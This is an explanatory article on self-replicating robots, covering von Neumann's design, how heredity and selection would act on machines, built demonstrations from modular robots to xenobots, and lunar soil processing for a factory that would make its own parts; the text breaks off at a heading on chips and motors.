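# Self-replicating robots that live off their environment: how they could work, and whether they would evolve survival strategies of their own

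## What is a self-replicating robot, and what must it contain?

A self-replicating robot is a machine that builds a working copy of itself, which can do the same. The most ambitious version would also gather energy and raw material from its surroundings and use them to build its offspring. Writers have discussed the idea since the late seventeenth century, when René Descartes's view of animals as machines led people to ask whether a machine could have young. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) prompted the further idea that such machines might evolve. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of how a machine could copy itself, and the first simple self-copying systems, in software and hardware, followed in the 1950s.

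In *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), a history of the subject, the artificial life researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin define a self-replicating machine as a machine or manufacturing plant that can collect and process the raw materials it needs and then make a copy of itself "within a defined range of environments". The definition includes whole plants, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. A colony of diggers, furnaces, lathes and assembly arms qualifies if together they can build another of every machine in the colony. The novelist Samuel Butler raised this possibility in *Erewhon* (1872), and the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse based his 1950s plan for a self-reproducing workshop on it. Some authors use "replication" for exact copying and "reproduction" for copying with variation, but usage is so inconsistent that Taylor and Dorin treat the words as synonyms.

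### Why "self" depends on the surroundings

Strictly speaking, nothing copies itself alone. Copying always takes a suitable structure and a suitable environment, as Taylor and Dorin point out, and the environment may do much of the copying. Even DNA, the usual example of a molecule that copies itself, needs a supply of nucleotides, the units it is made of, and many enzymes to join them, as Luisi (2016) notes in *Self-replication and self-reproduction*.

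The work a robot must do to copy itself can depend greatly on what its surroundings supply. In a room full of spare modules, each with its own motor, battery and processor, a robot made of ten such modules only has to find ten more and join them in the right order. The factory that made the modules has already done most of the difficult work. On bare rock, a robot would have to dig ore, separate the metals, draw wire, shape bearings, make microchips or do without them, and power all of this before it could begin to assemble anything. Both robots can be called self-replicating, although their tasks have very little in common. Engineers describe the difference in terms of closure, the share of its own needs that a machine can supply.

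Von Neumann met the same difficulty when choosing the parts for his imaginary machine. If the parts are too large and capable, he warned, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", because a machine made of whole organisms explains nothing about organisms. If they are too small, such as single atoms, the inquiry gets caught up in physics and chemistry before it reaches the question of organisation. As a compromise, in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he supposed about a dozen kinds of elementary part, floating in large numbers in a reservoir. One version of his list had four kinds of part for handling signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. He admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half, because it didn't explain how real matter comes to form such parts.

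The surroundings can supply the procedure for copying as well as the materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports a scale that Taylor proposed in his 1999 doctoral thesis. It runs from things that carry explicit instructions for their own copying to things whose copying is implicit in the physical laws of their world. Von Neumann's machine belongs near the explicit end because it carries a full set of instructions, while a growing crystal belongs near the implicit end because it extends its pattern without any.

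A claim that a robot replicates itself means little unless it specifies which parts, how much energy and what information the robot received, and how orderly its workplace was. Von Neumann held that one cannot call an automaton good or bad, reliable or unreliable, without specifying the environment in which it operates.

### Three kinds of replicator

Taylor and Dorin sort self-replicating machines by what their builders want from them. A *standard-replicator* is built only to copy itself faithfully. A *maker-replicator* also manufactures other goods. A single one sent to the Moon or a desert could multiply there and then produce whatever its owners order. An *evo-replicator* makes copies that vary, and natural selection acts on the variants. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) use the same division in *Artificial life*, a survey of the field.

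Most designers of maker-replicators try to prevent evolution. They treat a copying error that passes down the generations as a dangerous defect, because the machines might acquire abilities that nobody planned and slip out of control. Researchers who work on evo-replicators need such errors, because they hope to evolve machines more capable than any person could design, or to study how life on Earth became complex. Work on physical machines has mostly aimed at maker-replicators, while work in software has mostly aimed at evolution and has got considerably further with it than the physical work has.

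It is less clear that self-replicating machines can manufacture things without also being able to evolve. A 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories in space, which Taylor and Dorin discuss, suggested that any machine able to survive and reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. A cautious designer would like to leave that ability out. Von Neumann's design, the foundation for all of this work, also combined manufacturing with evolution. He wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful jobs and whose descendants could do harder ones.

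### Von Neumann's design

He began with a puzzle. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones. Yet a machine that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of the product, as well as the equipment to read that description and act on it. This suggests that the builder should be more complicated than the product, and that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

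Von Neumann thought a machine that copies itself should work from a written description, because copying by inspecting its own parts would fail. A working machine reacts to probing, so the inspection would disturb the original during copying. Its parts also connect in every direction, which makes it hard to track which ones have been inspected. He suspected that complete self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes as well. A written description is much easier to handle because it doesn't change while being read and can be laid out in a single line, like a punched tape.

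His machine therefore has a body of three units, and carries a description:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts around it.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description, whatever its content.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments, puts the new machine together with its description, and cuts the pair loose.
- The description of a machine X, written φ(X), is a chain of ordinary parts in a code that A can read.

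Give the body, A + B + C, the description φ(X) of some machine X. C starts A, which builds X. C then starts B, which copies φ(X). Finally C inserts the copy into X and releases the result, X + φ(X). Up to this point the body is just a general-purpose factory. The decisive step is to choose the factory itself as the product, by setting X = A + B + C:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

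One machine with a description has become two machines, each with its own description, and either can repeat the process. If reading or copying destroys a description, the machine needs to make more copies. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, describes such a cycle. The copier makes three copies from the original. The constructor uses up one, the offspring receives another, and the parent keeps the third so that it can reproduce again.

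The design works because φ(A + B + C) describes only the body, not itself. If it had to describe everything the offspring will carry, it would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on for ever. Even one description is too long to fit inside the machine it describes. When von Neumann worked the design out on a grid of cells, he found that a machine filling a block of *n* cells needs a description at least 2*n* + 12 cells long, so a machine filling 10,000 cells would need a description of at least 20,012.

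Von Neumann avoided this problem by using one description in two ways. The constructor follows each entry as an instruction to put a certain part in a certain place, and so builds the offspring's body. The copier reproduces the description mark by mark, without interpreting it, and the copy goes to the offspring. The description never has to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate a description of any length this way. Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the period, *From Idea to Reality*, compares the machine to a hugely complex Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, and which can read, carry out and copy the manual.

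The design may still seem circular, because the machine contains its own description. Von Neumann answered this by specifying A, B and C to work for any X before he chose a particular X. The body is therefore complete before anyone writes its description, and inserting the description does not change the body. The three units can reproduce only in combination. The constructor turns descriptions into objects, the copier turns one description into two, and the controller only switches them on and off.

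Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell. He did so five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and the comparison has held up well, because a cell translates its DNA into proteins and separately copies the DNA for its daughters. He also saw that the comparison was imperfect, since a gene probably contains general cues rather than a complete plan. Taylor and Dorin add that his machine builds a finished adult, whereas an animal or plant passes on information that an embryo uses to build itself, influenced by its surroundings.

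To turn the argument into a proof, von Neumann restated it using a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by the same fixed rules. There, building a machine means setting a patch of cells to the right pattern. He died in 1957 with the work unfinished, and his editor, Arthur Burks, completed it from the notes. By one estimate from that period, the machine and its description needed about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995.

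### How a change passes to the next generation

Suppose we add a fourth unit, D, that does a job unrelated to copying, and extend the description to φ(A + B + C + D). An accident then changes one element at random.

If the accident damages the constructor, the copier or the controller, the machine will usually stop making proper copies. If it damages D, the machine may do its other job badly, but its offspring will be sound because they are built from an intact description. In either case, the machine does not pass on the fault.

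An accidental change to the description leaves the machine that carries it as it was, since its body is already complete, but alters its offspring. The constructor builds the altered part, and the copier duplicates the altered description without interpreting it, so the offspring passes the change on too. Most such changes in the passages for A, B or C leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A change in the passage for D can be harmless to reproduction, in which case the offspring copies itself as before but has a new unit, D′, in place of D. Von Neumann recognised this as the biologist's distinction between lethal and non-lethal mutations. He included the capacity for inheritable mutation in what he meant by self-reproduction, partly to exclude crystals, which multiply in a sense but lack this capacity.

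This also settles von Neumann's puzzle about complexity. D can be any machine, and a description can grow longer, so a descendant can do more than its ancestor. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. In 1949 he guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate. His argument shows that complexity can increase, but it doesn't show that it will. His own grid machine is poorly suited to evolving, because most random changes wreck it.

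### Selection, with and without a score

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, heredity and selection. Variation means that members of a population differ, and heredity means that offspring tend to share their parents' distinctive traits. Selection occurs when some variants leave more offspring than others because of those traits. The population then shifts towards the variants that multiply best, without anyone intending it, and the shift can be quick. If two kinds of machine start in equal numbers, and each machine of the first kind leaves two copies per generation while each of the second leaves three, then after ten generations the second kind outnumbers the first by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

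In von Neumann's design, the copier provides heredity, and accidental changes to the description provide variation, as long as they are rare enough for good descriptions to survive. Selection has to come from outside the design, and it can take two forms.

Under *explicit selection*, a designer scores the variants and decides which reproduce. An engineer who wants a robot to walk might try a hundred control programs, measure how far the robot moves in a minute with each one, and derive the next hundred from the best ten. Under *implicit selection*, the variants that find parts and energy, avoid breaking down and copy themselves become common without anyone scoring them, and the rest disappear.

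The Norwegian-Italian researcher Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 was the first person to run evolution experiments on a computer, tried something close to each. His world was a row of squares, each empty or occupied by a small whole number. In the simplest version, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, the number 3 copied itself three squares to one side, the number −2 copied itself two squares to the other, and a collision between two copies produced a different number, which served as a mutation. A number lasted if there was room for its copies. This was implicit selection in nearly its simplest form, and the population adapted to its conditions. But Barricelli saw that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", so he changed the rules to let a number copy itself only with the help of another number at a particular place. Groups of mutually dependent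 numbers then formed and spread as units. When he set successful groups against each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli took a step towards explicit selection. When two groups of numbers were about to copy themselves into the same place, a simple board game now decided which one got it. The program read a stretch of sixteen numbers in each group as its strategy. Barricelli chose the test but did not rank the players or pick the parents himself. *From Idea to Reality* reports that the share of groups that played with some skill rose in several runs but not in all, and that in at least one run a parasite evolved and disrupted the further improvement of its host. Even with the game in place, selection could still favour other ways of getting copied.

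The same would hold for robots. A designer can score robots in a laboratory and discard the failures. But once machines with heritable differences copy themselves in the open, whatever copies itself best will spread, whether or not it does the job the designer intended. Von Neumann asked whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, but left the question unanswered because he could not treat it properly without a definition of "efficient". Unlike explicit selection by a designer, implicit selection needs no such definition.

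### From the logic to a physical machine

A constructor, a copier, a controller and a description are enough for a machine to replicate itself if finished parts and energy are supplied. Von Neumann put off the question of fuel, thinking he might later add a battery to his list of parts, and he ignored mechanical force. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the machine also cannot maintain itself, so almost any damage from outside could disable it. In addition to von Neumann's four components, a robot that lives off its environment needs ways to find and refine materials, collect and store energy, handle mechanical forces, and keep itself working until the copy is finished.

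The design's constructor can build any machine that the parts allow, which is more than copying requires, since a replicator only has to build a copy of itself. Much simpler physical systems copied themselves in the 1950s, but they started from units shaped to fit together, which again raises the question of how much the surroundings supply.

Taylor and Dorin see no theoretical barrier to a physical maker-replicator, but technical and economic barriers have so far kept any machine from copying itself from raw material unaided. In 2020 they judged that most work on such machines was still at the stage of concepts and prototypes, and a year later Gershenson and Čejková described factories where robots build robots as science fiction. Machines already make most of the components of other machines, but people still connect the steps from the mine to the finished product.

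## What have built machines managed to copy?

Since the 1950s researchers have built several machines that assemble copies of themselves, always from parts that someone or something else had made. The demonstrations differ in how finished those parts were, how neatly they were arranged, where the energy came from and who decided what the machine should do next. In a 1967 article, Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, German for "frame", for the raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools that a self-reproducing system receives from outside. The simpler the frame a machine needs, the more autonomous it is. Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments* that Zuse was willing to leave control in the frame too. He expected that to be the most practical design, though he admitted people would then ask whether the machine really copied itself. He began building an automatic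 assembly machine of this kind and abandoned it in 1974.

### Robots that grow under a human operator

In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots, with a person at a keyboard helping to control them. They set two conditions for calling this metabolism. The robot must grow through its own physical abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components. It may also receive nothing from outside except energy and material, meaning robots or robot parts.

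Their building block is a motorised bar, 28 cm long when contracted and 43 cm when extended. It weighs 280 g and contains two motors, a microcontroller, a Wi-Fi antenna and batteries. A magnet in each end turns freely, so bars can snap together at a wide range of angles. To detach, a bar pulls its magnet back into its shell. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

The main experiment used seven bars on a sloping course 3.9 m long. Three bars joined into a triangle and three into a star. The triangle then took in the star to make a flat six-bar shape, a diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against a weighted cylinder and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. Finally, the tetrahedron picked up the seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

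The folding step depended heavily on the course. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet, while the operator learned to control a tail that swung like an upside-down pendulum. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

The walking stick made the tetrahedron 66.5% faster down a 10° slope, but only when measured per second. In each step the robot with the stick covered less ground than the plain tetrahedron, 0.1979 body lengths against 0.2674. It came out ahead because it took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36:

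(0.1979 ÷ 16) ÷ (0.2674 ÷ 36) ≈ 1.665

Its speed also varied far more because it tended to turn away from the slope. Growth did not always make a robot faster, either. A triangle could steer, unlike a single bar, but it crawled at about a quarter of the bar's speed.

To find out how much the operator contributed, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each in which the bars moved at random. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of runs, helped by starting positions that imitated those of the physical trial. Only 9.2% of runs had a triangle and a star at the same time, so most of the diamonds must have formed by a different route from the operator's. The tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues conclude that more and longer runs would have produced one, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even if they acted at random, but the simulation doesn't establish this.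 Zero successes in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true chance per run of anywhere from zero to about 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000, the usual 95% bound), and the physical successes came from a person who was aiming for them.

Two further experiments come closer to what a self-sustaining population of machines would need. In one, a tetrahedron replaced a "dead" bar. It latched on to a spare, dropped the dead bar, which rolled down the slope, and then picked up the spare. In the other, a tetrahedron with a stick helped to make another tetrahedron. From a raised platform, it lowered its stick through a slot, caught the point where a triangle and a star had joined, and lifted. The star's two free bars then moved to the triangle's corners and completed the new tetrahedron. The team tried various set-ups over 61 trials, and after the last change, ten attempts produced three tetrahedra. Operator mistakes, low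 batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused many of the failures.

All of this is growth rather than full self-replication. Replication increases the number of working machines of a given kind, but the main experiment combined seven bars that could each move by themselves into one robot. The assisted tetrahedra come closer to replication, because the helper ended up with another tetrahedron beside it. But the helper had seven bars and the newcomer six, so the newcomer would have needed to find a seventh before it could help others in the same way. An operator also controlled the bars in every physical trial, either directly or by starting a prewritten movement, and the batteries were already charged. None of this breaks the two conditions for metabolism, which rule out physical help but not instructions.

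### From growth to a separate copy

In October 2026 the same laboratory, led by Hod Lipson at Columbia University, reported robots that do end up with a separate copy. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module made of two triangular segments with two motorised joints, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a crawling robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal.

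To copy the seal, the team scattered five spare modules around it. An operator watched the robot and sent it one command at a time to step forward, turn left or turn right. Whenever the seal bumped into a spare module in the right way, the magnets caught. Once it had collected all five, the new modules folded into a second seal while still attached to the first, and a preprogrammed sequence of opposing movements pulled the two apart. The parent kept its five original modules and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones, which is why Zhang and colleagues compare this to budding rather than to a cell splitting in half.

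The operator then drove the new seal through a few turns to show that it worked. The team reports one success with the seal and one with the trilobite, and has not yet tested whether an offspring can collect modules and produce a third robot. Replication has therefore been shown for only one generation, and a person did all the navigation and judged by eye whether each module had docked.

### Taking the person out by tidying the workplace

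Twenty-one years earlier, Lipson had helped build a machine that needed no steering. At Cornell University, Victor Zykov, Lipson and colleagues (2005) built cubes about 10 cm across, later called Molecubes. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, and electromagnets hold the cubes together. A tower of four cubes works as a bending arm. In about two and a half minutes, it built a second four-cube tower beside itself by setting down its own top cube, then fetching more cubes from fixed feeding points and stacking them. An arm cannot reach over a tower as tall as itself, so the half-built tower had to bend to help complete itself.

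The Cornell machine could run without an operator because its surroundings were orderly. People refilled the feeding points, the table supplied electricity, and every cube arrived with its program installed. The new tower was a complete copy, so it could in principle build another as long as people supplied cubes.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Neil Gershenfeld's group has pursued a similar idea for construction, with robots made from the same kind of lattice blocks that they build with. Such a robot could finish a large structure faster by first building more robots to help. A lone robot building a cube must carry every block from a supply point, so doubling the side of the cube multiplies the building time by about 16. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) calculated that this factor drops to about 8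 if the robot first builds a team that grows in proportion to the side of the cube, and to about 4 if the team also includes larger robots that carry larger blocks. They showed the self-replication only in simulation. They had built a physical robot, but MIT News reported that the connectors between its units were not yet strong enough for the necessary loads.

Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, replaced the magnetic joints with solder that small heaters in the modules can melt. Their robot moves like an inchworm and has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. It picked up new modules one at a time from a spot where a person placed them, and stacked them into a second robot. Each joint took about six minutes to melt and cool, or about 40 minutes for the seven joints between eight modules.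 A person had to wire up power to the second robot after its first module was in place, and a central computer sent the commands over Wi-Fi. Like the Cornell tower, the unfinished robot had to help, by moving its upper end to where the first robot could reach it.

The copy worked, and the two robots then built a small overhanging beam together, with one handing blocks to the other. *Recursive Robotic Assemblers*, Smith's thesis on the system, concludes that it demonstrates all the elements required for recursive assembly, in which robots build both structures and more robots. The direct test would be to have the second robot build a third.

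Later work on lattices has improved how robots build structures more than how they copy themselves. In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025) added heated solder plates to a new robot design so that one robot could eventually assemble others, but they left that for future work. Two of these robots built a bench that two people sat on, using blocks that people fed to them. *Reconfigurable Structural Robotic Assembly* (2026) presents a mobile robot that assembles a staircase but does not assemble another robot.

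### Robots that find their own parts

In 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn, Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a Lego robot that worked without an operator or a central computer. According to the review *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, the robot followed lines on the floor, detected four preassembled subsystems and joined them into a working replica, with magnets and specially shaped blocks to hold the pieces in place. The replica's controller came with the same program as the original's.

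The robot therefore copied a body but not the instructions for building one. The same is true of the seal, the Cornell tower and the MIT inchworm, whose instructions were already installed in the modules or came from a computer or a person. None of these machines has a part that copies instructions, as von Neumann's copier does, so offspring would not have inherited an error in a parent's program. Without heredity of their own, these robots could not evolve, however many copies they made.

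Chirikjian's group later used simpler parts. In 2007 it presented a robot without any memory that assembled seven subsystems into a copy of itself, and Kiju Lee and Chirikjian followed with robots that duplicated themselves from what they called low-complexity components. Removing the memory makes replication easier because a robot whose behaviour depends only on how its circuits connect can copy its controller by reproducing those connections, and nobody needs to load a program. However, the surroundings then have to guide the robot more. Zhang and colleagues class Lee and Chirikjian's 2007 machine, along with the Cornell cubes, among systems that needed structured and partly scaffolded environments.

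### Parts that move about at random

The machines described so far all fetch their parts. Parts can instead move about until they meet by chance, as molecules do. The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, the mathematician, did this in 1957 using only shaped blocks. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes two kinds of wooden block with interlocking surfaces, which joined into a chain when shaken.

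Loose blocks, labelled A and B, do not hook together however long someone shakes the tray. But if the experimenter adds a pair that is already hooked, its tilted blocks tip their neighbours into the position where they hook as well. A pair joined as AB produces more ABs, and a pair joined as BA produces more BAs, so the blocks are copying the first pair rather than just assembling themselves. The new pairs can do the same, so copying can continue until the loose blocks run out. The person shaking the tray supplies all the energy, while the shapes of the blocks alone control how they join.

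Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT (2005) did something similar with electronics. Their parts were tiles that drifted at random on an air table, each with latches and a small circuit. The experimenters supplied the energy through the moving air and the tiles' electronics. The original was a string of five tiles in a chosen order of two colours. When a loose tile bumped into the string, the circuits compared states, and the tile stayed only if it matched. The string collected a matching row, which then separated as a second string with the same order of colours.

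The Penrose pairs and Griffith's strings are very simple and do nothing useful, but unlike the more impressive robots, they pass information from parent to offspring, because the original's pattern determines the copy's. A string with a wrong tile could pass on the mistake. In *More Recent Developments*, Taylor and Dorin accept that some systems of this family could in theory transmit heritable mutations and so evolve. They add that copying takes so long, and requires such specialised surroundings, that any significant evolution in practice would need much more research.

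### Xenobots: copies made of frog cells

Living cells are by far the most capable parts that anyone has given to a replicating machine. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) used cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* that would normally have become skin. Once removed from the embryo, these cells stick together in clusters, which the team calls xenobots, that swim by beating tiny hairs. A xenobot moving through a dish of loose cells pushes them into piles, and a large enough pile becomes another swimming cluster within a few days.

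The researchers supplied the dish and the loose frog cells but did not steer the clusters. The cells carried their own energy from the egg. Kriegman and colleagues stress that the ability did not have to be specifically evolved or introduced by genetic manipulation.

A parent of about 3,000 cells naturally forms a sphere. Spheres can make offspring, but "the system normally dies out after that", Kriegman explains in the university's press release by Brown (2021), *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*. The team therefore ran an evolutionary algorithm, which applies explicit selection to designs, on a supercomputer for months. It tested billions of body shapes in simulation and produced, among others, a C shape resembling the video-game character Pac-Man, whose mouth gathers loose cells. Douglas Blackiston built C-shaped parents by hand, and they produced four generations of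 offspring, down to great-great-grandchildren, while spheres normally produced one.

The C shape itself was probably not inherited. Brown's account describes the offspring as looking just like their parents, and they were swimming clusters of the same kind of cell. But the C was designed on a computer, and Blackiston shaped the first generation by hand. The frog genome, which the team left unaltered, contains no instruction to form a C, and these cells round up into a sphere when left alone. No step in the process would pass the shape from the parent to the pile of cells in front of it. On this reading, the C gave the line a better start but was not a heritable trait. So evolution in the xenobot project took place among the simulated designs, not among the clusters in the dish.

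### Measuring how much a machine does for itself

One of the measures Chirikjian's group proposed for such comparisons is the *degree of self-replication*, which compares the complexity of the whole robot with that of its parts. It is high if a complicated robot is built from many simple parts, and low if one or a few parts already contain most of the complexity. When all the parts are equally complex, the ratio of the whole robot's complexity to that of an average part is the number of parts. That gives 5 for the seal and 8 for the MIT inchworm, if the inchworm's modules are treated as roughly equal.

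The seal's modules show why these figures are low. Each module contains two motors, a microcontroller, a battery, ten magnets and two frames, which makes 16 components without counting the gears, wires and screws. To build its offspring from those components, the seal would have to find and place 80 parts instead of 5, many of them small and each needing a particular position.

The other measure concerns the disorder of the parts before assembly. It uses *parts entropy*, which Arthur Sanderson introduced in 1984 for the design of assembly robots. If a part may lie in various positions and orientations with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

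*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A part has zero entropy if it always lies in the same slot, the same way up. If it is equally likely to be on any of 64 squares, facing any of four directions, it has 256 possible placements and an entropy of 8 bits. Five such parts, placed independently, have a total entropy of 40 bits. To build the robot, something has to remove that uncertainty, either by sensing where the parts are or by waiting for them to collide.

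| Machine | Parts in one copy | Where the parts started | What guided the assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 modules | Scattered on the floor | A person |
| Inchworm (Smith and colleagues, 2024) | 8 modules | One spot, fed by hand | A central computer |
| Cornell tower | 4 cubes | Fixed feeding points | Programs in the cubes |
| Lego robot | 4 subsystems | Within reach of lines on the floor | The robot's program and the lines |
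| Griffith's string | 5 tiles | Drifting at random | Matching between tiles |
| Penrose's pair | 2 blocks | Loose in a shaken tray | The shapes of the blocks |
| Xenobot (Kriegman and colleagues) | Hundreds of cells | Loose in a dish | The cluster's movement and shape |

The two measures have to be read together with the last column. The seal's spare modules lay in some disorder, but the operator found them by eye, so the seal did not handle the disorder itself. The inchworm and the Cornell tower faced almost no disorder. Griffith's tiles and Penrose's blocks coped with plenty of it unaided, but they copied only patterns, which could not move, fetch or build. None of the electromechanical machines, then, copied a capable body from disordered parts without a person to find them.

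Xenobots seem to escape this trade-off because they swim, gather scattered material and need no guidance, but their parts are already complex. Each part is a living cell with a complete frog genome that can move, stick to its neighbours and power itself. Gathering these cells into a pile adds less complexity than a single cell already has, so the cluster contributes little relative to its parts, even though counting parts would give xenobots by far the highest score in the table.

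Among the wheeled and modular machines, Lee and Chirikjian's robots assembled the simplest components, but people had still made those components. None of the electromechanical machines produced a motor, a magnet, a battery or a chip. A robot that starts with much simpler parts, such as wire, sheet and powder, cannot copy itself by assembly alone, because it has to manufacture the components first.

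## How can a machine make its own parts from raw material?

Making a robot from raw material requires a single system that can do every step from mining to final assembly and is small enough to copy. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories, describes a design for such a system on the Moon and proposes four phases for developing it on Earth.

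In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and installs a copy of its program. The copy must then build another copy, a requirement the team called the fertility test. In phase B, the robot also builds other useful products. In phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it has to make every part, including parts for the machines that make the parts. In phase D, it receives only soil and ore. The robots that copy themselves from ready-made modules belong to phase A, and the seal and the MIT inchworm have not yet passed the fertility test.

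### From the ground to an inspected part

The Moon has no enriched ores because it never had flowing water to concentrate them, as *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* explains. A factory there would mostly dig ordinary soil. The soil in the Moon's dark plains is about 20% silicon, 13% iron and 7% aluminium by weight, with nearly all of these elements in compounds with oxygen. Prospecting therefore matters less than on Earth, except for materials such as nickel, cobalt and tungsten, which should occur at some craters in the remains of metallic meteorites.

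In the NASA plan, robots resembling front loaders would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, carry the soil inside and put the waste back in the pit. Digging and hauling are the steps closest to what machines can do today, and driverless trucks already work in some mines on Earth. The planners worried more about how a robot would find its way over rough ground. They proposed surrounding the site with radio beacons, so that a robot could work out its position to within a centimetre without sophisticated vision. Other robots would melt the soil into flat basalt slabs to give the machinery a level floor. The builders of the Cornell tower also made their robots' job easier by simplifying the surroundings, but the NASA factory would have to do this work itself.

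The factory then has to sort the soil, since each grain may contain several minerals. The NASA plan separates the minerals with an electric field and extracts the elements with hydrofluoric acid. The factory would have to recover the acid, because lunar soil contains only about 174 parts per million of fluorine.

*How to Build a Biological Machine*, by Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, proposes refining metal oxides with an electrochemical method called the FFC process. A solid piece of oxide sits in molten calcium chloride at 950 °C, and an electric current draws out the oxygen and leaves the metal. A mineral that contains several metals would produce a mixed alloy, which is rarely useful except for structural parts, so the plant has to purify the oxides first. The oxygen also gradually converts the graphite electrode into carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. The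 plant must capture these gases to recover the carbon, which is scarce on the Moon.

The NASA factory would cast basalt, iron and aluminium in moulds that it made itself, and use a laser to finish the parts that need more precision. It would make electrical wire by wrapping aluminium in spun basalt thread. Casting and cutting are mature techniques, but a self-replicating factory also has to make its own moulds, cutting tools and furnace linings, and replace them as they wear out. Human industry usually gets these from separate suppliers.

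Assembly is harder to automate. Robots that copy themselves from modules join only a few parts, all designed to attach easily, whereas one small electric motor can have dozens of parts that must be wound, pressed or glued into place. Car factories do such work with special equipment built for one product, which they make many thousands of times. A self-replicating factory must assemble every kind of machine it contains, each perhaps only once or twice per copy.

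Finally, the factory has to inspect what it has made. Software is fairly easy to check, and the NASA team suggested comparing two copies of the program and consulting a third or fourth if they differed. Checking a metal shaft requires a precise measuring instrument, which the factory must also be able to make. Without reliable inspection, a worn tool in one factory could produce a slightly faulty tool in the next.

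### Metal, oxygen and solar cells from simulated lunar soil

Most recent experiments on lunar soil try to refine it, mainly to produce oxygen for astronauts and rockets. The leading method, molten regolith electrolysis, melts the soil (regolith) and passes an electric current through it. Oxygen bubbles off at the positive electrode, and metals collect at the bottom. The method needs no water or added chemicals, which suits a machine that has to live off its surroundings.

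In late 2024 NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources tested a reactor on 25 kg of simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber. The process ran for nine hours (NASA, *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*). *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that external heaters took two days to bring the soil to about 1,400 °C, and an electric current then heated the melt to more than 1,700 °C. The reactor produced 575 g of oxygen, which is 2.3% of the soil's weight and roughly 6% of the oxygen in it, since lunar soil is about 40% oxygen.

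The metals stayed behind in a mixed slag. A moon base that only needs oxygen for breathing can throw the slag away, but a machine building another machine needs the metals separated and pure enough to use. The test therefore substantially advanced oxygen production but contributed much less to making parts.

Blue Alchemist, a project by the space company Blue Origin, is more ambitious and comes closer to what a self-replicating factory needs. The system is meant to turn lunar soil into solar cells, power cables, silicon, metals and oxygen. *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* (Blue Origin, 2025) reports that the system passed its critical design review, an engineering check on whether a detailed design is ready for the next stage. Blue Origin planned an autonomous demonstration in a simulated lunar environment for 2026.

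In April 2026 Blue Origin announced a narrower result, the extraction of oxygen from simulated lunar soil. heise online's *Blue Origin extracts oxygen from regolith* describes the device, called Air Pioneer, which combines a reactor with a purification unit. The simulated soil was modelled on a small sample from the Apollo missions, according to Antena 3's *Compania Blue Origin a lui Jeff Bezos a reușit să separe oxigenul*. The company says the reactor also yields iron, aluminium and silicon. These are the company's own claims, and even if they hold up, metal and silicon are still far from a working machine. If Blue Alchemist does produce solar cells and cables without human help, it will have automated the whole route from soil to finished part for two important products, but people would still need to build the reactor, the furnaces and the robots that run them.

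### Why chips, motors and bearings are hard

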